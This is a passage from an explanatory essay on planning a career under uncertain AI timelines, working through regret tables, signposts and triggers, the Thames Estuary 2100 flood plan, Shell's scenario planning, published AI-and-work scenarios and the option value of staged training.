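Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computing power, investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals. They give specific dates their lowest rating. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is, but they seem a reasonable guide to which signals to trust more.

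The usefulness of a forecast also depends on the decision. Someone choosing a three-month course in the latest accounting software mainly needs to know what AI will do next year, and the trends give some indication of that. The accountancy applicant needs to know about 2029 and the decade after it. Sarma and colleagues say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little practical difference to policymakers, but it could matter a great deal to someone who would qualify in 2029. No current method can reliably distinguish between those two arrival dates.

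## Choosing a plan without trusting one forecast

If nobody can tell the accountancy applicant whether to expect AGI in 2027 or 2030, they can look for a plan that does tolerably well either way. Planners have faced the same problem with floods, droughts and wars, and researchers have developed formal methods for it. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by the RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), suggested that people ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

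### Robust decision making

In ordinary decision analysis, an analyst estimates how likely each future is and picks the plan with the best average result. This breaks down when people can't agree on the probabilities, because they will then pick different plans. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer robust decision making for such cases. The analyst starts with the plans, tests each one in a great many futures and looks for the conditions under which it goes wrong:

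1. List the possible plans, the uncertain facts and a measure of success, and build a model that connects them. The applicant's uncertain facts might include the speed of AI progress, how quickly firms adopt it and how much accounting their clients buy.
2. Run every plan through the model for many combinations of those facts, often thousands.
3. Find out what the failures have in common. A plan might fail mainly when AI progress is fast *and* firms stop training juniors.
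4. Compare what each plan gives up, and in which futures.
5. Change the plans to repair their weak points, add harder futures and repeat.

The applicant estimates probabilities only after working out what would make a plan fail. Suppose they find that full-time training fails only if local firms stop hiring trainees before 2032. They still have to judge how likely that is, but they no longer need an opinion about AGI. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as using computation to improve decisions instead of predictions.

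### A regret table for the applicant

One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much less a plan yields in a given future than the best plan for that future would have. Someone choosing a career can work this out by hand for a few plans and a few possible futures.

Suppose the applicant has three options: stay with accountancy and take the full-time course, switch now to work less exposed to AI, or follow a staged plan of starting the course part-time while keeping a job and deciding each year whether to continue. The scores below are only illustrative. They show, from 0 to 100, how well the next 15 years turn out after costs, with the regret in brackets.

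| Plan | Fast AI progress | Middle | Slow | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 20 (40) | 60 (10) | 100 (0) | 40 |
| Switch now | 60 (0) | 65 (5) | 60 (40) | 40 |
| Staged | 50 (10) | 70 (0) | 85 (15) | 15 |

The staged plan is the best one only in the middle case, but it is close to the best in the others. Someone who follows the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, would pick it.

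That rule uses no probabilities. To see how much they would matter, give the middle case a 30% chance and call the chance of fast progress p, which leaves 0.7 − p for slow progress. The average scores are:

- stay: 20p + (60 × 0.3) + 100(0.7 − p) = 88 − 80p
- switch now: 60p + (65 × 0.3) + 60(0.7 − p) = 61.5
- staged: 50p + (70 × 0.3) + 85(0.7 − p) = 80.5 − 35p

The staged plan beats staying if p is above 7.5 ÷ 45 ≈ 17%, and beats switching if p is below 19 ÷ 35 ≈ 54%. An applicant who puts the chance of fast progress anywhere between those limits would choose the staged plan, so a more precise forecast wouldn't change the decision. If the chance of the middle case rises to 50%, the limits fall to about 6% and 43%.

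Forecasters outside the limits would still choose differently, and there may be plenty of them, given how widely the experts in the 2023 survey disagreed. The staged plan has the advantage of costing little when it turns out to be the wrong choice:

| Chance of fast, middle and slow progress | Stay | Switch now | Staged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, 30%, 65% | 84 | 61.5 | 78.8 |
| 35%, 30%, 35% | 60 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
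| 65%, 30%, 5% | 36 | 61.5 | 57.8 |

In the top and bottom rows, the staged plan scores four or five points less than the best plan. Staying scores 25 points less than the best plan when fast progress is likely, and switching scores 22 points less when slow progress is likely.

### When the staged plan loses

These results depend on the scores, so the applicant should check how much the scores can change before the choice of plan changes. A part-time course might cost more than expected because it delays a qualified accountant's salary. The warning that AI progress is fast might also come too late to act on, in which case the staged plan would do no better than staying.

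| Change to the staged plan | Its scores | Its largest regret | Chance of fast progress at which it has the best average (middle case 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50, 70, 85 | 15 | 17–54% |
| Costs 5 points more | 45, 65, 80 | 20 | 28–40% |
| Costs 10 points more | 40, 60, 75 | 25 | None |
| Warning comes too late | 20, 70, 85 | 40 | None |

If the staged plan is about 7.4 points worse than in the original table, it is no longer the best on average, whatever the chance of fast progress. On these assumptions, the applicant should give up no more than 7.4 points for flexibility.

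At 10 points, the two ways of choosing conflict. The staged plan's largest regret is still the smallest of the three, but no set of probabilities makes it the best plan on average. Choosing at random, with a 40% chance of staying and a 60% chance of switching, would give average scores of 44, 63 and 76 in the three futures, which beat the staged plan's 40, 60 and 75. Staying or switching must therefore have a better average than the staged plan. Someone who needs to avoid a very bad result might still choose the staged plan, because its worst score is 40 and staying could leave them with 20.

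The result in the last row can hold even if the warning isn't certain to come in time. With a 35% chance of fast progress and a 35% chance of slow progress, the original staged plan is still best on average if the warning has at least a 36% chance of coming in time.

### Assumption-based planning

A regret table compares complete plans, but it doesn't help people notice the assumptions they have overlooked in a plan. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning to find those assumptions, originally for the US Army. Lempert counts it among the methods that robust decision making combines.

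Planners take an existing plan and write down everything that has to be true for it to succeed. They then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning that something plausible could make them fail while the plan is still running. For each of these they choose:

- a signpost, which is an indicator that would show the assumption weakening
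- a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold
- a hedging action, which prepares for its failure.

The applicant's plan assumes that firms will still hire junior accountants in 2029. This assumption is load-bearing, and the fall in young people's employment in US jobs exposed to AI suggests that it is vulnerable. The number of junior posts that local firms advertise would be a reasonable signpost. As a shaping action, the applicant could get a training contract before paying any fees, so that one employer has committed to training them. As a hedge, they could choose modules that also count towards another qualification.

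The plan also depends on the law still requiring large companies to have their accounts audited. That is unlikely to change by 2029, so the applicant can set this assumption aside. The method is useful in large part because it shortens the list of things to worry about.

### How London plans for a rising sea

A signpost is useful only if someone has decided which reading, called the trigger, would make them act. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways around such decisions.

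Planners first work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its target. They list the actions that could replace it then, and work out when each of those would also fail. They link the actions in sequence to make a map of possible routes, which shows where some early choices rule out later ones. The planners pick a route that keeps good alternatives open, carry out only its first steps, and decide in advance which conditions would make them switch to another route.

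Thames Estuary 2100, the flood plan for London and the Thames Estuary, works in much this way, and Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) uses it as the teaching example. The government approved the plan in 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the planners assumed that the sea would rise 90 cm by 2100 but made the plan adaptable to a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

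The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes when a high or storm tide could overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. The owners of the upstream walls have to raise them before closures reach that level, so that the barrier can stay open on more high tides.

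The limit applies to an average. The Environment Agency told Carbon Brief that 50 closures in one exceptionally stormy year wouldn't by themselves make the risk of failure unacceptable. The applicant could also apply a limit to an average, since monthly job figures are erratic too.

The planners also separate what they will do from when they will do it. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if projections of sea level change, the deadlines may move, but the heights to which the defences must rise will not. Deadlines for decisions work backwards from the time needed to build:

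decide by = date the present defences stop being adequate − time needed to replace them

The agency expects the barrier to stop giving enough protection against storm tides in 2070. Design and construction take many years, so the agency plans to choose a replacement or upgrade by 2040. Three of its seven options include a second set of gates and locks for ships, which it expects London to need by 2120 but can't justify paying for on current projections.

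Waiting costs money because the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses, and demand for land in the area is very high.

### What the reviews changed

The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Besides sea level, it watches such things as the condition of the defences and the number of homes. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the results of the first full review:

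| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's replacement or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea was rising about as fast as the planners had expected, so they had no reason to move the 2070 date, according to Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). But the barrier was closing more often, and Brand and Haigh's simulations of tides and storm surges helped bring the first upstream deadline forward by 15 years. The planners would have missed the need for an earlier deadline if sea level had been their only signpost.

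The review also found that the options were closer in value than they had seemed in 2012, when the agency favoured two of them. The agency now keeps all of them open.

The remaining date came into doubt in August 2026. Greenwich Wire (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says officials have told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are being used more than expected. The IET, a British engineering institution, cites the same report and gives the cost as at least £20 billion.

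If the agency still needs the 30 years that its 2023 deadlines allow between choosing and finishing, it should choose sometime between 2020 and 2030, and the early part of that period has already passed. Even with the 20 years allowed in the 2012 plan, it would have to choose sometime between 2030 and 2040. So a warning can come late even when a plan is well monitored and the change is as gradual as sea level rise.

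### Setting triggers for AI

Planners have much less time to respond to AI progress than to sea-level rise. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold in the five years between the Environment Agency's checks.

If the applicant would need two years to move into other work, a trigger has to go off two years before the accounting jobs disappear. In two years, the time horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. A trigger based on AI's abilities would therefore have to be set far below the level that threatens the job, and would probably cause false alarms. Job figures cause fewer false alarms but come late.

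It makes sense to use both, with a mild response to the early signpost and a stronger one to the late signpost. The thresholds here are only examples:

| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of *APEX-Accounting* tasks that the best model gets right on all eight attempts (at most 2.6% in July 2026) | 50% | Review the plan, and find out what another route would cost |
| Junior accounting posts advertised locally, averaged over a year | One third below the 2026 level | Pay for no further training without a job offer |

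Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice in their RAND report. They recommend separating actions that are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline, and tying each timeline-dependent action to suitable evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before a product is on sale, while workforce policy can respond to visible effects such as job losses and wage changes.

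They give two examples of developments that should make planners revise any assumption of a long timeline: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to recognise. The second is harder, and planners can't act on it if they disagree about whether it has happened. Kwa's estimate of the share, for example, was far below what his own equation needed to explain METR's findings.

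Partly for this reason, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. The barrier's limit of 50 closures is different because engineers know why more would be a problem. The applicant can compromise by letting a trigger force a review on a fixed date, with a default action if the review is inconclusive. That leaves room for judgement but makes it harder to explain away bad news.

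The RAND report also warns that its own advice on workforce policy, to wait for visible effects, works only if disruption takes years. If AI rapidly automates a wide range of office work, there may be no time to observe and adjust, and retraining may fail because few comparable jobs remain. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining programmes in advance. They also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

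An applicant who waits for the job figures is partly betting that progress will be slow. Savings are the closest personal equivalent to advance preparation. They help whatever happens, even if a signpost appears too late to act on.

### Objections

The choice of futures can change which plan wins. If the applicant leaves fast progress out of the regret table, the largest regret is 10 for staying and 15 for the staged plan, so staying wins. In robust decision making, a computer generates thousands of futures, so an awkward one is harder to overlook, but people still set the limits on each input. Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to anchor on futures that seem comfortable and probable. The applicant can also ask someone who disagrees with them to suggest a future.

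Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-thousand future counts as much as a likely one. Its ranking of two plans can also change when a third is added that nobody would choose. Suppose the applicant could borrow heavily to buy into an accounting practice, with scores of 0, 0 and 130. The best score for slow progress is now 130, so the staged plan's largest regret rises from 15 to 45, while staying remains at 40. Staying therefore now ranks above the staged plan, even though neither plan's scores have changed.

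This is a good reason not to rely on the rule alone. The applicant can use regret to find each plan's weak point, then use rough probabilities to judge whether it matters, as in the 17–54% calculation. A rough range is often enough for this, even when a single number would be a guess.

Hedging also costs money. A part-time student starts earning a qualified worker's salary later, just as the Environment Agency ties up land it may never use. Sarma and colleagues point out that fear of a disaster can justify almost any amount of preparation if nobody considers how else the money could have been spent. The answer is to set a limit, such as the 7.4 points in the example, and to abandon the hedge if it exceeds that limit.

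Some hedges are easier for a group than for one person. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning when nobody knows how soon AI will transform the world, argues that uncertainty matters even more for how people act together, as a portfolio, than for what each person does. A couple can apply this idea if one partner trains for a profession exposed to AI and the other stays in work that AI is less likely to affect. Each can then commit fully and avoid the drawbacks of committing in stages.

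### Evidence of better results

There is little evidence that these methods improve outcomes. The Environment Agency reports that other countries are adopting the Thames approach, but that shows only that planners find it attractive. The plan has helped planners spot one problem decades ahead and keep useful options open. But the water levels it was designed for haven't occurred yet, and no one can observe how London would have fared under a fixed plan.

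Nobody seems to have tested signposts in career planning by having similar people plan with or without them and comparing their earnings years later. Past cases give a rough idea of how they might work. A medical student who heard Hinton's advice in 2016 could have watched the number of radiology training places instead of giving up on the field. US programmes were still adding places in 2025, so a plan to leave if places fell would have given no reason to leave that year.

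Job figures would have been less help to a student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022, aiming for one of the occupations most exposed to AI. By July 2025, when the US payroll data showed young workers in those occupations 15% behind, the student would already have paid for three of the four years.

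## Scenario planning and the evidence that it helps

The applicant's regret table began with three possible futures, and leaving one out changed which plan won. Scenario planning is a method for choosing the futures. A scenario is a consistent account of how the world might develop, and planners write several so that they can test a plan in each:

1. List the driving forces, meaning whatever could change how the plan turns out.
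2. Separate the forces whose effects are already settled from those that are still uncertain.
3. Combine the most important uncertain forces into a few consistent futures.
4. Test the plan in each future.
5. Choose what to watch for signs of which future is arriving.

### How Shell used scenarios

The best-known user of scenario planning is the oil company Shell. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Pierre Wack and his colleagues developed the method there. Shell's planning system in the 1960s looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Around 1970, planners at its French company built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. The scenarios were little help, because each suggested an obvious strategy that conflicted with the others.

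They made more progress by looking for what Wack calls predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to appear. For example, after heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin, anyone can predict trouble about a week later in Benares, far downstream.

To find such elements in the oil market, Shell's planners studied each exporting country's reserves and how much extra income it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a use for much more income, so those able to pump much more oil had little reason to do so. The planners concluded that a sharp rise in prices was coming, and that only its date and size were uncertain.

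In September 1972 they showed senior managers two groups of scenarios, one with a supply crisis and one without. The crisis-free group showed how much luck the company's existing plans required. One of its scenarios needed "three miracles": huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters happy to run down their reserves, and no wars or accidents.

Top management adopted the method, but no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the scenarios. For 1973 the planners added "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The oil embargo began that October, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

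This is a success story about one company, told by the man who ran the planning, and the analysis of the exporters may have mattered more than the scenarios. But other companies took notice, and by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, reported using scenario planning, according to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

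### A two-by-two for the applicant

The accountancy applicant can make four scenarios by combining how quickly AI gets better at accounting (capability), fast or slow, with how quickly firms adopt it (diffusion), fast or slow. Capability could count as "fast" if, by the end of 2029, the best model gets at least half of the *APEX-Accounting* tasks right on all eight attempts. Diffusion could count as "fast" if, by then, most local firms let AI do the month-end close and only have a person review it. The entries below are illustrative.

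| Future | Job advertisements | Pay | Hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast capability, fast diffusion | Few junior posts, and most others ask for a licence or years of experience | Holds up for experienced accountants, falls for those who have to change career | Firms stop replacing most juniors who leave |
| Fast capability, slow diffusion | About as many as now, though more mention AI | Little change | Close to normal, but could drop suddenly once firms adopt |
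| Slow capability, fast diffusion | Fewer for routine bookkeeping, more for checking AI's work | Rises for good reviewers, falls for routine work | Fewer trainees, who start reviewing earlier |
| Slow capability, slow diffusion | About as many as now | Keeps pace with other office work | Firms replace most leavers |

The full-time course is worthwhile if AI progress and adoption by firms are both slow, and probably isn't if both are fast. If AI is capable but firms are slow to adopt it, the applicant may have time to qualify and gain experience first, so starting early is valuable. If firms rush to adopt weaker tools, the outcome depends largely on whether the applicant can get one of the remaining trainee posts.

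Job advertisements look much the same in both slow-diffusion futures, but in one of them firms could cut junior hiring as soon as they decide to use the tools already available. This is another reason to watch AI's abilities as well as job advertisements.

The grid also has the weakness that Wack found in France. Its only advice is to train if change is slow and do something else if it is fast, which the applicant already knew. They could follow Wack's approach and look for what is already settled, such as how many local accountants will reach retirement age by 2035 and how many students are already training. They could also ask what the firms want. A partner may earn more by replacing three trainees with software and one reviewer, but still needs somebody to take over the clients eventually.

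### Why a detailed story feels likely

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely, because more things have to come true. People often judge the more detailed scenario more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, after a 1983 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

Take a story in which AI masters the month-end close by 2029, large accounting firms adopt it within a year, they stop taking trainees, and smaller firms copy them. Suppose the first step has a 60% chance, and the others have chances of 50%, 50% and 60% if everything before them has happened. The chance of the whole story is:

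0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9%

The claim that accounting firms will stop taking trainees must be at least as likely as this story, because it covers the story and every other way of reaching the same result. But a reader may find the story more convincing because each step seems to explain the next.

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that scenario exercises could make several outcomes seem too likely at once, so that the probabilities people gave to a complete set of alternatives added up to more than 100%.

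Suppose the applicant starts with 25% for each quadrant, then reads four vivid stories and changes the figures to 50%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which sum to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% but gives 36%, 25%, 21% and 18%. The quadrant with the most vivid story has gained 11 points, even though the applicant has learned nothing new about AI.

Paul Schoemaker, who studies decision-making, argued in 1993 that this bias can be useful. People are usually too confident in the future they expect, and a persuasive story about a different one may counteract that.

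### Experiments on scenario thinking

Schoemaker tested this by asking MBA students for ranges around their forecasts of things like market share. The ranges widened after the students worked with scenarios, which suggests they became less confident. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question again.

Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study did use a control group. Psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident, not less, in their forecasts for the next five decades on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate.

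The kind of story may matter too. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, people's estimated ranges can shrink when they have to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they don't believe their own reasons.

Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops in which experts from transport companies, government and other organisations judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Working through several scenarios changed 55% of the judgements at a state transport department and about 70% at an ocean port, where average confidence stayed at 81%.

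In a third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. This suggests that scenarios may lead people to consider staged plans, but the evidence is weak. The workshop had no control group, and the questionnaire showed which options were more flexible. Nobody checked whether the flexible choices worked out better.

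The workshops also showed a danger in reading only one scenario. The organisers assigned each expert, largely at random, to a single scenario for the morning. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% of changes overall. Someone who reads only *AI 2027*, which has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred, could be swayed in the same way.

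In the largest experiment, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to receive about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or none (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The forecasters then predicted world events from September 2011 to April 2012. Scenario training improved their accuracy, but probability training improved it more.

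Among people who worked alone, average Brier scores for forecasts made in a question's first week were 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. (Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5 instead of 0.25.)

The scenario lessons included a warning against probabilities that sum to more than one, so the result doesn't show that writing scenarios helps people who haven't had that warning. The questions also stayed open for about three months on average, far shorter than a career.

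Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested how scenario planning affected the decisions of 252 graduate management students. It made them less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated their own decisions.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures found it easier to abandon the old strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. The applicant could also find it hard to change plans after paying for a year of the course.

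There is less evidence from real companies. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that firms using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may simply be more likely to do scenario planning. Companies also have trouble acting on scenarios, as Shell did. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) argues that firms get the full benefit only if they link the scenarios to their other processes. For the applicant, that could mean using the four futures to set the triggers for reviewing the plan.

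None of these studies followed people choosing a career. They give some reason to expect that scenarios will make the applicant more willing to change plans, but much less reason to expect that scenarios will improve forecasts.

### Published scenarios for AI and work

Several organisations have published scenarios for 2030 that the applicant can start from. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only how capable AI becomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) combines six uncertainties. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) varies both AI progress and how ready workers are for it. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly varies the scale and speed of AI's impact, and whether employers use AI to cut costs or to do more.

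| Scenarios | What varies | Number | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Capability | 4 | None |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | 5 | None |
| World Economic Forum | AI progress, workforce readiness | 4 | Calls all four "plausible" |
| O'Reilly | Scale and speed of impact, cutting costs or doing more | 4 | None |
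| Karger and colleagues | What AI and robots can do | 3 | Economists' averages, from 14.0% to 47.4% |

The OECD scenarios, which use information up to October 2025, are already out of date. In "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in October 2025. In "Progress Slows", it can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. By November 2026, leading models could already finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. At least for software, this rules out "Progress Stalls", and AI has roughly reached the "Progress Slows" level three years early.

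AI capability is also a poor guide to hiring, as two of the UK scenarios illustrate. Both have a capability score of 3 out of 5. In "Augmented Growth", firms mostly use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable and real wages grow. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment rises to recession levels and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, while demand for experienced experts holds up.

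Slow AI progress may not be safe for the applicant either. Even in "Slow Burn", the mildest UK scenario, accountancy is among the sectors that AI affects most, and the losses fall mainly on junior and routine roles. In the earlier regret table, staying in accountancy gets a perfect score if AI progress is slow, which looks too generous for someone who still needs a trainee post.

The five UK scenarios have an important gap because none explores in any depth the applicant's future, in which AI capabilities advance quickly but adoption is slow. This is because the Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could prevent this.

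O'Reilly considered using capability and adoption as separate axes, then merged them because adoption seemed to be limiting AI's effects. Merging them leaves the other axis for demand. If firms use AI only to cut costs, and not to serve more clients, the result could be what he calls the "Slow Squeeze", in which entry-level jobs decline slightly each year without anything that looks like a crisis. But the merged axis hides the difference between tools that don't work yet and tools that firms haven't adopted yet. O'Reilly suggests repeating the exercise with other pairs of uncertainties, so the applicant could also draw a grid with capability and adoption as separate axes.

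### Whether to attach probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they think AI's future is too uncertain. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", but considered a much wider range plausible. The Government Office for Science has another good reason to leave them out. The future could mix several of its scenarios or move from one to another, so it is unclear what a 20% chance of "Slow Burn" would mean.

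Probabilities can also discourage people from thinking about unlikely futures. Derbyshire (2025) argues in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that risk assessments should therefore go beyond probability. He also ran an experiment comparing words such as "probable" and "plausible".

But readers who get no probabilities still have to decide how seriously to take each scenario. They may treat all of them as equally likely, or favour the most vivid. Either could mislead them, because writers don't choose scenarios only for their likelihood. For example, CFG chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, partly to provoke thought. Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to score, so nobody can learn much about which writers to trust.

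Bengio and colleagues draw on both the OECD scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts, which seems sensible for a report with many readers. But the applicant has to choose one plan, and the best choice can depend on the probabilities, as the regret table showed.

They can reduce the risk of inflated figures by estimating the chance of crossing each dividing line *before* writing any stories. Suppose they give fast capability a 70% chance. They think fast diffusion has a 40% chance if capability is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow:

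- fast capability, fast diffusion: 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%
- fast capability, slow diffusion: 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%
- slow capability, fast diffusion: 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%
- slow capability, slow diffusion: 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

These probabilities always sum to 100%, but the inputs are guesses, so the applicant should vary them. If the 40% could be anything from 20% to 60%, the chance that both are fast ranges from 14% to 42%. On the central figures, the most likely future is one in which AI can do much of the work but most firms haven't adopted it. The applicant could then qualify in 2029, when the job market still looks normal, and have little time to gain experience before it changes.

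## Career decisions made in stages

If the applicant may have only a few years in the job before the market changes, whether to train depends on what the course costs and how much it adds to their pay.

### How long a skill has to last

Suppose a course raises someone's pay by w a year, and each year there is a chance h that this premium disappears for good, perhaps because firms stop hiring people with that skill. Money in the future is also worth less than money today, at a discount rate of r a year. The premium is then worth about:

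value = w ÷ (r + h)

The risk of losing the premium works like a higher discount rate. If the course costs C, including lost earnings, it pays for itself when:

h < (w ÷ C) − r

A course that costs 60,000 and adds 10,000 a year to income, with a discount rate of 3%, pays for itself if h, the annual rate at which the premium ends, is below 16.7% − 3% = 13.7%. At that rate, the premium has a 50% chance of lasting at least about five years (ln 2 ÷ 0.137 ≈ 5.1). Five years of the premium brings in only 50,000, but some premiums last for decades, which makes up for the ones that end early.

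| Yearly chance of losing the premium | Median life of the premium | Value of 10,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 200,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | 125,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | 77,000 |
| 13.7% | 5 years | 60,000 |
| 30% | 2 years | 30,000 |

If a forecaster gives a probability P that something will happen within T years, the matching steady annual rate, h, is −ln(1 − P) ÷ T. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, which makes h about 2% a year. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, which makes h about 40% a year or more. The course looks like an excellent choice if h is 2%, but a hopeless one if it is 40%.

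Both are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but the premium lasts until employers stop paying it. If the applicant starts a two-year course in autumn 2027, then to cover the cost, the premium has to last about seven years after they qualify, until late 2036. Someone who expects fully capable AI in 2028 could still take the course if they thought firms would need another eight years to stop paying for accountants.

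The formula leaves out several things that matter:

- The course takes time, and the premium could vanish before it starts. A delay of L years multiplies the value by e^(−(r + h)L). For a two-year course, that lowers the limit on h from 13.7% to 9.9%.
- Careers end. With 25 working years left the limit is 13.4%, hardly different from the original figure, but with eight years left it is only 4.6%. (Both figures ignore the delay.)
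- The premium may grow before it disappears. Growth of 3% a year raises the limit by three percentage points.
- The premium is the difference between two jobs. If AI threatens the applicant's present job more than accountancy, qualifying could be worth more than the accountant's pay alone suggests.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows h. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The premium is then worth either 200,000 or about 30,000, an average of 115,000, and the course looks like a good bet. An applicant who averaged the two rates first would get 16%, value the premium at 53,000 and turn the course down. Averaging the values is the right method, because compared with a rate of 16%, a rate of 2% adds more to the premium's value than a rate of 30% takes away.

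Even so, in half the cases the applicant would spend 60,000 on something worth 30,000. They would do better if they could find out which case they were in before paying for the whole course.

### Paying in two steps

Suppose training has two stages that cost 10 each, and leads to a job worth 40 with probability p. Someone who commits to both stages at the start gets, on average:

40p − 20

Now suppose that reliable news arrives after the first stage about whether the job will exist. Someone who stops after bad news always pays the first 10, but pays the second 10 only if the job is there:

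−10 + p(40 − 10) = 30p − 10

The difference is 10(1 − p), the cost of the second stage multiplied by the chance of not needing it. Committing at the start makes sense only if p is above 50%, while the staged approach is worth starting if p is above 33%.

The gain looks smaller beside the option of never starting, which costs nothing:

| Chance of the job | Commit to both stages | Decide after the first | Gain over the best fixed choice |
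| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −12 | −4 | 0 (don't start) |
| 40% | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 12 | 14 | 2 |

The last column shows the option value, which is the value of being able to decide later. It is highest for people who could reasonably go either way and low for those almost certain to finish or to stay away, because the news is unlikely to change their decision.

Real news is less reliable. If p is 50% and the news is right 80% of the time, the trainee gets good news and pays for the second stage half the time, but gets the job in only 40% of all cases. The average result is (0.4 × 40) − 10 − (0.5 × 10) = 1, down from 5. If the news is right only 75% of the time, the gain disappears. After bad news, the trainee would still have a 25% chance of a job worth 40. That chance is worth 10 on average, the same as the cost of the second stage, so the trainee might as well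 carry on.

Staging can also slow people down. If part-time study delays the job enough to cut its value from 40 to 36, the gain with perfect news falls from 5 to 3. If the news is also only 80% reliable, the staged course loses 0.6 on average, and the applicant would do better not to start.

A further objection to starting at all is that news about AI also reaches people who haven't enrolled. Someone who waited for reliable news before paying anything would get p(40 − 20), which is 10 when p is 50%. That is twice as much as they would get from starting, so waiting is better unless the delay lowers the value of the job by more than 10.

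Waiting might hurt the applicant, because firms may take on fewer trainees each year. The applicant also can't find out from the news whether they are any good at accountancy. A cheap first stage is a reasonable compromise. If the first stage costs 2 and the second 18, the total cost is unchanged, but the staged course is worth −2 + 0.5 × (40 − 18) = 9, almost as much as waiting.

### Schooling as a series of choices

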